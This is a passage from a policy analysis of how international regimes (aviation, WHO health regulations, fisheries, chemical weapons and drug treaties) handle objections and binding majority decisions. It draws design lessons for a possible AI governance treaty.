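Here the Council can bind a state that voted no. The state can avoid being bound only by persuading a majority of members to disapprove or by leaving the convention. Formally, this power is as strong as the power of the parties to the Montreal Protocol to adjust a phase-out.

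Governments accept it mainly because flying would be dangerous if pilots from different countries followed different rules in the same airspace. Even a government that would have preferred a different rule wants everyone to follow the same one. It also helps that article 3 exempts state aircraft, including those used by the military, customs and police, so the rules don't restrict the flights that governments care about most. Governments only have to ensure that those aircraft fly with due regard for the safety of civil ones.

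A similar exemption would weaken an AI treaty more. Civil aviation rules are still useful when military aircraft over the ocean are exempt, but a limit on training dangerous models would achieve much less if armed forces could train them.

### The deadline in the health regulations

WHO's main rules on outbreaks are the International Health Regulations. They require governments to report certain health events and to maintain the capacity to detect and respond to them. The first version under this name, from 1969, covered six diseases. Members rewrote the regulations in 2005 to cover a much wider range of threats.

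The World Health Assembly, in which each member state has one vote, adopts these rules under article 21 of WHO's constitution. Article 22 makes them binding on every member after due notice, except for members that reject them or make reservations by a stated deadline. WHO also uses the term "reservation" for an existing member's partial refusal of a new rule. The other parties can challenge a reservation, and the Assembly can refuse to accept it if it conflicts with the purpose of the regulations. A state that rejects an amendment outright faces no such review.

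WHO can use this procedure only for subjects listed in article 21, such as quarantine, names of diseases and the labelling of medicines. For broader agreements it uses article 19, which requires each state to ratify. The South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, contrasts the health regulations with the Pandemic Agreement, which members approved under article 19 in May 2025. According to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), 124 states voted for that agreement.

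WHO has also shortened the time between adopting a rule and applying it. Amendments from 2022 entered into force two years after WHO notified governments of them, according to a Government of Canada notice. The next set took effect after twelve months, and governments had ten months to respond.

### The 2024 amendments

The COVID-19 pandemic prompted the new amendments. Many governments thought WHO had lacked the authority to investigate the outbreak properly, particularly when China slowed the process. The United States was among the first to propose changes, and *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* cites its formal proposal of April 2022.

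Members adopted the final text by consensus on 1 June 2024, according to RNZ (2025). The text created a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency", gave WHO the task of helping countries get fair access to vaccines and other health products, and set up a committee to help governments apply the regulations. Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* (2024) reports that the State Department under President Biden said the changes would strengthen global health security while fully respecting each state's sovereignty.

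President Trump's administration took the opposite view and sent WHO a formal rejection on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. In a joint statement published by the American health department, Secretary of Health Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the amendments gave WHO too much influence over American health policy. They complained of vague terms, too little public consultation and a requirement for digital health documents. They also argued that WHO was open to political influence and censorship, most notably by China.

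In HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), Kennedy made the stronger claim that the rules would let WHO order global lockdowns. This is wrong, because the regulations leave governments free to make their own health laws and WHO has no power to enforce the regulations. The Congressional Research Service adds that no member had ever used the formal dispute procedure against another. Health Policy Watch quotes Lawrence Gostin, a legal scholar who helped draft the regulations, calling Kennedy's statements "falsehoods".

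The complaint about WHO's expanding role was better founded, because the amendments give WHO new tasks, such as helping countries obtain health products. But they do not let WHO compel any government to hand over those products.

New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper, reported that eleven of the 196 parties to the regulations rejected the amendments. The older version continues to apply to them, and they can withdraw their rejections at any time. Britain used its ten months to review the text and accepted all of it, according to the UK Parliament. On 19 September 2025, the amendments took effect for the parties that had accepted them by silence. The new committee was due to hold its first meeting from 31 August to 2 September 2026, according to *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight* (Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar, 2026).

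### The order of events

The dates matter because the rejection and the withdrawal are easy to run together.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | The first Trump administration gives notice that it will leave WHO; President Biden cancels it in 2021 |
| April 2022 | The United States proposes amendments to the health regulations |
| 1 June 2024 | WHO members adopt a new set of amendments, with American support |
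| 19 September 2024 | WHO notifies governments, which starts the ten-month period for rejection |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump, back in office, orders a second withdrawal |
| 22 January 2025 | The United States formally gives notice |
| 18 July 2025 | The United States rejects the amendments |
| 19 September 2025 | The amendments take effect for states that accepted them |
| 22 January 2026 | The United States declares that its withdrawal is complete |

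Kennedy and Rubio said that without a rejection, the amendments would have bound the United States "regardless of our withdrawal". They were right about at least the first four months, because the amendments took effect in September and the United States did not plan to leave until January, so it needed the opt-out even though it was leaving.

In the statement announcing the departure, HHS blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19, a politicised bureaucracy and the influence of hostile countries, but did not mention the amendments. The original withdrawal order had declared that the amendments would not bind the United States, but the first attempt to leave came two years before the United States proposed changing the regulations.

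### Has the United States left?

WHO's constitution has no exit clause. Völkerrechtsblog's *Can the US Leave the WHO?* explains that the constitution's drafters accepted withdrawal only in response to an unacceptable amendment to it. Congress was uneasy about this in the 1940s, so the United States joined in 1948 on the condition that it could leave with a year's notice if it met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. The other members accepted this condition unanimously.

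The United States has not paid its debt to the World Health Organization (WHO). Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* puts the debt at $133 million or more, while CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* cites a WHO figure of $278 million. The Just Security article, written by legal scholars, concludes that the United States legally remains a member because payment is a condition of leaving. It predicted that WHO would treat the country as an inactive member, as it did with seven Soviet-bloc states that tried to leave in 1949 and 1950.

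Other governments have avoided settling the matter. In May 2026 they agreed to suspend the United States' voting rights from May 2027 if it still hadn't paid what it owed, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. Losing its vote can't matter much to a government that says it has already left. The Assembly also took note of Argentina's attempt to leave but decided to do nothing further for now, as Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO*.

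WHO's constitution has no exit clause, so WHO can keep a place open for a later American government, but it cannot make the present one take part. The United States stopped its funding and recalled its staff at the start of 2025, a year before its withdrawal was due to take effect. KFF reports that WHO cut almost 3,000 jobs, 22 percent of its staff, between January and June of that year. A year's notice of withdrawal might offer equally little protection to an AI agency that depended on one leading state for money or experts.

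### Did the opt-out fail?

The American case is weak evidence that opt-outs fail to prevent exit. The United States had not been outvoted, since members adopted the amendments by consensus with the support of American delegates. It had decided to leave before it used the opt-out. Its complaint was about the organisation, which an opt-out from a rule would not address. Canada's departure from the whaling commission in 1982 was similar.

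The case doesn't show that opt-outs work either. The United States would presumably have tried to leave WHO no matter which procedure the regulations used. A better test would be a government that wanted to remain in WHO but couldn't accept the new rules. Some of the other ten states that rejected the amendments may fit that description, and most of them seem to have stayed. But WHO can't enforce its regulations, so a government could also have accepted the amendments and done little to carry them out. Staying after a rejection therefore doesn't prove that the right to reject kept a government in.

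The long deadline allowed a new American president to reject amendments his predecessor had supported, because the election of November 2024 fell inside the ten-month window. With a three-month window, the amendments would have bound the United States before he took office. He might then have ignored them, or cited them as another reason to leave. An AI agency would face the same choice between a short window, which makes a new rule harder to undo after an election, and a longer one, which gives an incoming government a less drastic response than exit.

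The amendments, unlike the shipping framework, placed little burden on the United States once it had rejected them, so the administration had less reason to pressure other governments.

### Which health rules still bind the United States

The answer depends on the rule and on whether the withdrawal is valid.

| Rule | If the United States is still a WHO member | If it has left |
| --- | --- | --- |
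| 2005 health regulations, with the 2022 changes | Binding | Disputed; the American government says they no longer apply |
| 2024 amendments | Not binding, because it rejected them | Not binding |
| Pandemic Agreement | Not binding, because it has not ratified it | Not binding |

When the United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, the earlier version continued to apply to it. The United States has always had a reservation to that version. Under this reservation, state governments may have to carry out some of the duties because the federal government lacks the power to do so.

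KFF reports that the Trump administration no longer considers itself bound by the health regulations at all. That position would be fairly natural if the United States were no longer a WHO member, though non-members can also choose to join the regulations. If WHO's lawyers are right about the unpaid dues, the United States still has to report serious outbreaks under the older text.

As replacements, the administration has explored agreements with individual countries to share information about outbreaks and has considered building its own detection system. Some American states disagreed with the withdrawal and sought their own partnerships with WHO.

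## Fisheries objections that must be justified

Other states usually lose little when a state rejects a health rule or departs from an aviation standard, but they can lose a lot when it rejects a catch quota, because its extra fish come out of a stock that everyone else is trying to protect. In 1995 the European Union used an unconditional right to object, much like the one in the whaling convention, to reject its share of an Atlantic quota, and within days Canada seized a Spanish trawler. Some later fisheries treaties let members object only for stated reasons, and outside panels have reviewed three objections under the South Pacific treaty.

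### The halibut dispute of 1995

Greenland halibut, also called turbot, is a deep-water flatfish that Spanish trawlers catch just outside Canada's 200-mile fishing zone. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which manages fishing there, limited the 1995 catch to 27,000 tonnes. Its members voted to give Canada 16,300 tonnes and the European Union 3,400. Spanish and Portuguese ships had been catching most of the halibut, so the EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes, 69 percent of the limit.

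NAFO's treaty allowed this, but the EU's new quota and the other members' quotas now totaled 42,230 tonnes, 56 percent over the 27,000-tonne limit. If the EU had caught its new quota, the other members would have had to accept a combined 8,370 tonnes instead of 23,600 to stay within the limit. None of them had agreed to that, and they could also have objected.

On 9 March 1995 Canadian officers fired warning shots at the Spanish trawler Estai on the high seas, boarded it and took it to Newfoundland. Spain sued Canada at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction. Canada and the EU had already settled in April 1995. Their agreement gave the EU more fish than the vote had and put observers on every ship, so both sides had gained something by acting alone.

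Governments were negotiating the United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement at the time and finished it that August. Article 28 requires states to give fisheries bodies efficient and speedy decision procedures. Most scholars who have studied these bodies think unlimited objections undermine the bodies' decisions. A 2001 treaty for the south-east Atlantic required objectors to give reasons. NAFO's members agreed on a similar reform in 2007, which took ten years to enter into force.

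### How the South Pacific convention limits objections

The South Pacific fisheries convention of 2009 took effect in 2012 and covers the high seas between Australia and South America. It created the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), whose commission sets catch limits. The members first try to reach consensus. If the chair decides that they have exhausted every effort to do so, they can adopt a measure by three-quarters of the votes cast, and the measure binds all members 90 days after they receive notice.

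Article 17 gives a member 60 days to object to a decision, but only on the grounds that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against that member or conflicts with the convention or the international law of the sea. Discrimination can be "in form or in fact", so a member can object to a rule that looks neutral but treats it unfairly in practice.

A South Pacific objector must also adopt an alternative measure that is equivalent in effect to the one it rejects and starts on the same date. Norway has no such obligation under the whaling convention.

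A review panel then checks the grounds and the alternative. The objector names one panellist, the commission's chair names another, and the two sides agree on a third to preside. If two states object on the same grounds, they share a panel of five. The panel must be set up within 30 days after the objection period ends and has 45 days to report, so the process takes at most 135 days from the original notice.

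An annex sets out the consequences of each finding. If the panel finds discrimination, it can approve the objector's alternative, modify it or recommend another. If it finds a conflict with the law, the commission holds an extraordinary meeting. An objector that fails on every point can be bound by the original decision.

Members can't object to emergency measures, which the commission may adopt when fishing or a natural event seriously threatens a stock. These measures are temporary, and the commission must reconsider them at its next meeting. A member that thinks a measure is unlawful can still start the convention's binding dispute procedure.

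### Russia's missing share in 2013

All three reviews concerned jack mackerel, a fish found off Chile and Peru and far into the Pacific. Catches peaked at five million tonnes in 1995, and by the end of 2010 the spawning stock had fallen to about 3 percent of its unfished level. At its first meeting, in early 2013, the commission limited that year's catch on the high seas and in Chilean waters to 360,000 tonnes. It divided this limit among the fleets according to their 2010 catches.

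Russia had reported a catch of 41,315 tonnes for 2010, all from one ship, the Lafayette. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013), French officials who inspected the ship in Tahiti in January 2010 found no fishing gear on board. Peruvian records showed that four Peruvian ships had transferred 31,275 tonnes of fish to it that year. SPRFMO's staff left the Russian figure out of their catch data, and Russia's share for 2013 was zero.

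Russia objected and set itself a quota of 19,944 tonnes, the share its reported catch would have entitled it to. It promised to stop fishing if the combined catch of all fleets reached 360,000 tonnes.

The panel upheld the complaint of discrimination, although it never determined how much fish the Lafayette itself had caught. Russia had a long history in the fishery, and nobody had given a convincing reason for leaving it with nothing while the other fleets, possibly including recent arrivals, divided up what would have been its share. The panel found no conflict with the convention or the law of the sea.

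However, Russia's own quota failed the test of equivalence. Chile expected to reach its limit within days, so any Russian catch would probably have come out of the shares that slower fleets still expected to catch. New Zealand argued that no quota for Russia could ever be equivalent, because it would either raise the total catch or cut someone else's share. The panel disagreed, since members also have a right to object to quota decisions, but its remedy left Russia little better off than if the panel had accepted New Zealand's argument. Russia could fish only once the total catch seemed likely to fall short of 360,000 tonnes, and it had to stop if the fleets reached that figure.

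Russia agreed to follow the recommendations a month later, according to SPRFMO's *Russian Federation accepts Recommendations* (2013). The reported catch for the year was 6,877 tonnes below the limit, a shortfall equal to about a third of the tonnage Russia had claimed. Russia did better in the next negotiations, which gave it 13,445 tonnes for 2014.

The legal article *Implementing Article 28 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement* judges the 2013 review positively overall but warns that if a panel reads "equivalent" strictly, the objector may find the replacement just as unacceptable as the original.

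### Ecuador's request for enough fish to run one ship

In January 2017 the members fixed each fleet's percentage of the jack mackerel catch limit through 2021. Ecuador was still dealing with a major earthquake and missed the meeting. Its letter asking for more fish arrived on the third day, too late for the working group to accommodate it, and its share was set at 0.2391 percent.

That came to 1,377 tonnes in 2018. Ecuador asked for 6,500, which it said was the minimum needed to make running a single ship worthwhile. It lost the vote 13 to 1 and objected.

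The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018) records that the panel found against Ecuador on all three questions. Ecuador had relied on its status as a developing country, but so were many of the other members with quotas. The other members had considered Ecuador's requests even though it made them late. But the panel warned that refusing to increase Ecuador's share might become discriminatory if it went on long enough.

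Ecuador had proposed to take its extra fish from a "reserve" of 58,418 tonnes, so that no other fleet would lose anything. This was the difference between the 576,000 tonnes that the commission thought safe to catch from the whole stock and the 517,582 tonnes that it had divided among the fleets. The panel found that this difference was needed to cover fishing in Peru's and Ecuador's own waters, where the commission can set binding limits only if the coastal state agrees. If Ecuador moved some of that allowance to the high seas, the total catch could rise above the safe level.

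Ecuador had transferred its entire 2018 quota to Chile less than four weeks before objecting, as it had done with its quota every year since 2015. This probably didn't help its case, but the panel said it didn't invalidate the objection.

Ecuador eventually got a larger share by negotiating. In 2020 it agreed to apply the commission's rules in its own waters, and its share rose to 1.2638 percent without reducing anyone else's. This was slightly more than the 1.13 percent it had sought in 2018, but the new share also had to cover Ecuador's coastal catch. In 2022 Ecuador transferred nearly all of its quota to other fleets and caught five tonnes.

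### Ten years of quotas in five days

By 2023 the stock had recovered, and the commission raised the limit by 20 percent to 981,833 tonnes. It also reset the shares for ten years. Chile, whose fleet was catching about three-quarters of the fish, got a larger percentage, and three newcomers got 1,100 tonnes each. To make room, the commission cut everyone else's percentage by about 7.9 percent of its previous value. The measure passed by 13 votes to 3, with China, Peru and Russia against.

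Russia's quota still rose, from 29,543 to 32,649 tonnes, because the limit was so much higher. But Russia wanted to keep its old percentage, so it objected and set itself a quota of 35,452 tonnes.

In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023), the panel rejected Russia's main argument, that a member's percentage share can't fall without its consent. If that were right, any member that stood to lose could block a change to the shares. Russia also failed to prove that the outcome itself was discriminatory, since the same cut had applied to every fleet whose share fell.

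The panel did find discrimination in the way the commission had reached its decision. The members had negotiated ten years of quotas in five days, and the panel knew of no earlier consultations on the shares. Of the only six members that had caught significant amounts of jack mackerel since 2017, three voted no, while all ten voting members without significant catches voted yes. In the panel's view, the commission had hurried the process and paid too little attention to the interests of Russia and members in a similar position.

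This finding could matter to a state that fears being outvoted by members with little at stake, as a leading AI state might. The commission had enough votes and broke no rule of the convention, but it was still held accountable for how it treated the minority.

The panel raised Russia's quota to 33,974 tonnes, 1,325 more than the commission had given it. Russia remained bound by the rest of the measure, including the overall limit. SPRFMO's *Article 17*, a list of members' objections, includes none after this one.

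China had also objected but withdrew its objection on 2 June 2023, about two weeks after the panel was formed. It had caught no jack mackerel in 2022 and transferred most of its quota to others, so it may have decided that its case would be hard to argue.

| Objection | Tonnes set by the vote | Tonnes the objector claimed | Result of the review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia, 2013 | 0 | 19,944 | Only what the other fleets left under the limit |
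| Ecuador, 2018 | 1,377 | 6,500 | No increase |
| Russia, 2023 | 32,649 | 35,452 | 33,974 |

### Did the conditions reduce objections?

There is little sign that the justification requirements stopped outvoted states from objecting. In the 2018, 2022 and 2023 votes on jack mackerel, members were outvoted five times. Three of those defeats led to an objection, though China later withdrew its own. The other two were Peru's, and it didn't object to either.

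The conditions may have done more to limit the size of the claims. The EU's objection in 1995 added 15,230 tonnes, or 56 percent, to a limit of 27,000 tonnes. Russia's claim in 2013 equalled 5.5 percent of the limit, Ecuador's added 1 percent and Russia's second claim added 0.3 percent. The difference is partly because Russia and Ecuador had only a minor part in their fishery, while the EU had dominated the fishery off Canada. But objectors also knew they would have to defend their numbers, and Russia took care both times to say that it accepted the overall limit.

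The reviews were also fast, with the panels reporting between 69 and 82 days after the objections. The panellists Russia had named signed findings that went partly against it. Russia sent a delegation to The Hague in June 2023 to argue over a few thousand tonnes of fish, even though most of the other members opposed its war in Ukraine. Nobody seized a ship or left the organisation.

That is a good record, but the stakes have been small. No South Pacific panel has yet told a powerful state to accept a rule that the state considered a threat to its security or a major industry. Such a state might not have grounds to object, because a rule can seriously harm a state without being discriminatory or unlawful. It would then have to comply, break the rule or leave, as it would under a binding majority vote.

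The jack mackerel limit has a larger gap than the one objections create, because Peru has never agreed to apply the commission's rules in its own waters. The limit for the whole stock is only a recommendation there. In 2022 the total catch was 959,028 tonnes against a recommended maximum of 900,000, and some members complained that Peru had caused an overshoot for the fourth year in a row. The excess was more than forty times the extra quota that Russia won in 2023.

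### When equivalence can't be measured in tonnes

The meaning of "equivalent" was disputed even for catch limits, which are measured in tonnes. Russia argued in 2013 that its measure was equivalent because it respected the total catch limit, but the panel required it to protect the other fleets' shares as well. On that reading, an objector to a quota can gain very little, because a quota is only a number and raising it for one fleet takes fish from another.

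The 2023 panel was more flexible. It judged that a slightly larger Russian quota was unlikely to push the total over the limit, because Russia often didn't catch its full quota. It then allowed Russia a 15 percent increase on the previous year, the usual maximum for annual changes to the overall limit. The result was within 80 tonnes of the midpoint between the two sides' figures. This was a sensible compromise, but if it was equivalent, it's hard to see why Russia's own figure, only 4 percent higher, was not.

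A compute threshold would raise the same difficulty as a quota. A panel could easily compare a state's threshold with the agency's, but one set ten times higher would clearly not be equivalent.

Rules about methods leave more room for real alternatives, because two methods can achieve the same thing. Suppose an AI agency requires outside experts to spend four weeks trying to make a new model misbehave, and a state objects because it would rather have its own inspectors examine the model's internal workings. To find out whether the state's method might be just as good, a panel could try both on models with planted faults and count how many faults each one caught. The panel would need access to the models, agreement on which faults matter, and probably more than 45 days.

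When equivalence is hard to measure, the outcome of an objection depends on who has to prove it. The 2018 panel wanted compelling evidence from a member that called a decision unlawful. If an AI agency demanded equally strong evidence that an alternative test was equivalent, few objections would succeed, and the procedure would be close to a binding vote. If the agency had to prove that the alternative was worse, a state could escape the rule with any test that looked plausible. The agency could make a review panel's job easier by stating in the rule what a test must achieve, such as the share of planted faults it must find.

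## Lists of controlled chemicals and drugs

A fleet that wins an extra thousand tonnes of jack mackerel barely affects the stock, but a single state that keeps making a nerve agent, or lets its factories export a dangerous drug without a licence, can undo much of what the others have agreed. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the main drug treaty of 1961 both bind even states that vote against a change to the treaties' lists. A second drug treaty, from 1971, lets a state decline part of a new listing but requires it to apply minimum controls.

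### An objection that gives no exemption

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, bans making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. Its Annex on Chemicals lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with few or no uses except in weapons. States must declare facilities that work with more than small amounts of these chemicals, and must admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty.

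The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides a hard route and an easier one for changing the treaty. Amendments to the main text take the hard route. A majority of all the parties must vote for the amendment, none may vote against it, and every state that voted yes must then ratify it.

Paragraph 4 allows the easier route for annex changes that are purely administrative or technical, and for all changes to the Annex on Chemicals, even political ones, so governments gave up their veto over the list of chemicals. They kept their veto over a few annex provisions that stay on the hard route. These include the rules for challenge inspections, in which one party demands an inspection of a site in another, and which are among the most intrusive inspections.

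Paragraph 5 sets out the easier route:

1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 elected states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal. Decisions of this kind need two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes.
3. Every party then has 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes the decision.
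4. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, decides at its next session. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* tells it to seek consensus. If that fails, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours to keep trying, and the members then decide by two-thirds of the votes cast.
5. An approved change takes effect for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets a different period.

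An objection under article XV, unlike Norway's objection to the whaling ban, only moves the decision from the Council to the Conference, where all members can vote. Suppose the Council recommends listing a chemical, state A objects, and the Conference votes 100 to 40 in favour. The listing then binds A and the other 39 opponents. If the vote is 90 to 50, it falls short of two-thirds and the listing binds nobody. An objector therefore gains time and a larger audience, but it escapes the rule only if more than a third of the voters oppose the listing.

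The Conference also decides whether a disputed change meets the conditions of paragraph 4. The whaling convention does not assign this kind of decision to anyone. At least one draft AI treaty cites article XV.

### How the Novichoks got onto the list

In March 2018 an attacker in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, from one of several families of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent. Skripal survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained a Novichok. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers with the attack. Russia denied involvement.

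Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to add them to Schedule 1 because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon. An AI agency that published a list of dangerous training techniques would run a similar risk.

Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical to harm people, even one that is not on a schedule. Listing the Novichoks would also require countries to declare them and admit inspectors. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families, and Russia responded with its own proposal.

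| Step | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted | 16 October 2018 | Late November 2018 |
| Executive Council | Recommends adoption, 14 January 2019 | Declines to recommend adoption, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Revision | None | Russia drops one group of chemicals, 24 September 2019 |
| Conference adopts | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
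| In force for all parties | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (2019), Russia's ambassador called the joint proposal politically motivated and too narrow. He also doubted that one of its example chemicals existed, because its molecules would be more than twice as heavy as those of the nerve agent VX. Russia let the Council adopt the recommendation by consensus but dissociated itself from the decision. According to McLeish's *Use of novichok agents*, no Council member had done that before.

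The Russian proposal had five groups of chemicals. The first two duplicated part of the joint proposal, and the third was a single additional Novichok. The fourth consisted of carbamates, unrelated nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The OPCW's staff concluded that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

In *Statement by Nicola Stewart, Deputy Permanent Representative of the UK*, Stewart (2019) had no substantive objection to the first two groups, but warned that Russia had defined them so narrowly that they could create loopholes. The whole proposal failed in the Council because of the fifth group.

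The Council's vote exposed a gap in article XV, which requires the Council to recommend either adoption or rejection. The Council had voted down a draft recommending adoption, but it had not recommended rejection. OPCW staff treated the failed vote as a recommendation to reject and started the 90-day period. The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019) argued that the staff had no authority to interpret the vote this way. Russia was right that the text doesn't cover the case, but the argument soon stopped mattering because Burundi's objection sent the proposal to the Conference anyway. A rule modelled on article XV should state what a failed vote means.

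Global Affairs Canada's *Canada alarmed by Russia’s objection to banning Novichoks under Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) accused Russia of obstruction, but the objection could delay the joint proposal only until the Conference met in November. On 30 April Russia offered to merge the two proposals. The three Western sponsors refused and insisted on separate decisions.

After consultations over the summer, Russia dropped the fifth group of chemicals from its proposal. OPCW's *Note Verbale 1868 from the Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation* (2019) shows that three days later it asked the Conference to treat the rest of its proposal and the joint proposal as "a package". At the Conference, the United States said it could join a consensus on the Russian chemicals too. The formal proceedings took a few seconds. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment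 decision(s)* (2019) reports that the chair brought down the gavel once for both proposals and the delegates applauded.

The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019), and no government had to ratify the changes. Schedule 1 gained four entries: two for the Novichok families in the joint proposal, one for Russia's additional Novichok and one for the carbamates. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the new list still has gaps, including a Novichok family that neither side had proposed.

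### What Russia gained by objecting

The objection gave Russia some time. If nobody had objected, the Western proposal would have passed in mid-April 2019 and could have taken effect around mid-October, nearly eight months before it did.

Such a delay can help a state, because it doesn't have to declare a facility it dismantled before the listing took effect. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish its chemical weapons institute at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks were developed. Costanzi and Koblentz note that Russia would never have to declare the site if it finished the demolition by June 2020. That doesn't prove that Russia objected in order to avoid declaring it.

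In the chemicals case, the objection probably gained Russia little. Canada's ambassador said that Russia had chosen a vote it knew it would lose when consensus was possible. If Russia had dropped the fifth group in February, it might well have got the other four then. But the objection brought both proposals before the same meeting, so Russia could present its acceptance of the Western list as half of an exchange. A government accused of using the weapon in question would have found it much harder to accept the list without getting something in return.

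Russia also had reason to think it would lose a vote. The day after the Novichok decision, the Conference adopted the OPCW's budget by 106 votes to 19, with 17 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, partly because it paid for a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. McLeish, in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, reports that Russia considered the team's mandate illegitimate. Unlike the Montreal parties, OPCW members vote when they have to, and Russia and China remained members after losing this vote. However, the budget required little of either government beyond its share of the money.

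The Novichok listing was the first change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules since the convention took effect in 1997. Because the members adopted the listing by consensus, no state has yet had to declare a chemical that it voted against listing.

### The 1961 drug convention and the cannabis vote

Drug lists have produced much closer votes. Under the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* of 1961, a party or WHO can ask for a change to the treaty's schedules. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of 53 elected states, then decides by simple majority. A state that disagrees can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, but it can't opt out.

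Cannabis was in both Schedule I, which carries the treaty's standard controls, and Schedule IV, which adds the strictest controls and also includes heroin. In January 2019 WHO recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV. The Commission postponed the vote twice, and more than 600 experts from over 100 countries attended meetings on the proposals.

On 2 December 2020 the members voted 27 to 25 to accept the change, with Ukraine abstaining, according to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2021). The United States, Britain, India and most EU states on the Commission voted yes, while China, Russia, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria voted no. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the change would have failed.

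Twenty-seven governments changed the list for every party to the treaty, against the wishes of several large countries. But the vote loosened a control, so the 25 opponents did not have to do anything new. UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020), a statement from the UN's drugs office, stresses that cannabis remained in Schedule I. A government could still keep its own strict ban.

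On the same day, the Commission voted 27 to 24 against removing cannabis extracts and tinctures from Schedule I. The United States had voted to remove them but remained bound by the control, and this caused no crisis. A better test of the procedure would be a narrow vote to ban a drug that companies in the losing states sell or that doctors there rely on.

### Minimum duties for a state that declines

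The United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), which has 184 parties, covers hallucinogens such as LSD and many stimulants and sedatives. The drafters probably gave governments more protection because drug companies made some of these substances and doctors prescribed them. A listing decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the Commission's members, or 36 of 53, so the 27 votes that changed the status of cannabis would have been nine too few.

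A state can also decline part of a listing. Under article 2(7) of the 1971 convention, the Commission's decisions take full effect 180 days after the UN Secretary-General sends them out. Within that time, a government may give written notice that "exceptional circumstances" prevent it from applying all the controls on a newly added drug. It must state its reasons, but nobody has to approve them.

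The government must still apply minimum controls, which depend on the drug's schedule. Suppose doctors in state A prescribe a sedative, and the Commission adds it to Schedule I. States must normally restrict Schedule I drugs to research and very limited medical use. If A gives notice in time, its doctors can keep prescribing the sedative, but the 1971 convention requires A to license the firms that make, trade and distribute it. A must also require prescriptions, control imports and exports, send statistics to the UN's narcotics board and punish people who break these rules.

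If the Commission instead moves a drug to a stricter schedule, a state that declines the move must keep applying the old schedule's controls. The worst outcome for the other parties is therefore that that state's controls stay the same.

A state that declines a drug listing may apply weaker controls than states that accept it, but it must still meet a minimum set in the treaty. The whaling opt-out, by contrast, requires nothing of the objector, while the fisheries treaties require an equivalent measure. Because the drug treaty's drafters wrote the minimum in advance, no panel has to decide whether the objecting state's controls are good enough.

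The minimum keeps many of the controls that matter most to other countries. If A's doctors prescribe too many sedatives, they mainly harm A's own patients, but uncontrolled exports of the drug from A's factories would harm people elsewhere. A minimum works less well when the state wants to continue the dangerous activity itself. An AI treaty could let a state decline a lower compute threshold if it kept the old one and reported every training run above the new one. The other members would then know about the runs but couldn't stop them.

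The drafters also need to know in advance which controls will matter. Licences and prescriptions suit almost any drug, including drugs invented after 1971. It is harder to predict which AI tests will still be worth requiring in five years.

### How far states follow the binding lists

Nobody outside a few governments can say how well states have obeyed the Novichok listing, because the system relies heavily on states' own declarations. Russia has always denied researching or producing Novichoks, so by its own account it had none to declare. A state can still keep a chemical secret after a binding vote has removed its legal excuse for doing so.

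The record on declared chemical weapons is easier to check. OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fourth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2019) notes that Libya, Russia and the United States missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles. The three countries continued destroying the weapons under inspection, and by April 2019 the OPCW had verified the destruction of 96 percent of the world's declared chemical weapons. Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining the OPCW and refused a visa to the head of the team investigating the attacks.

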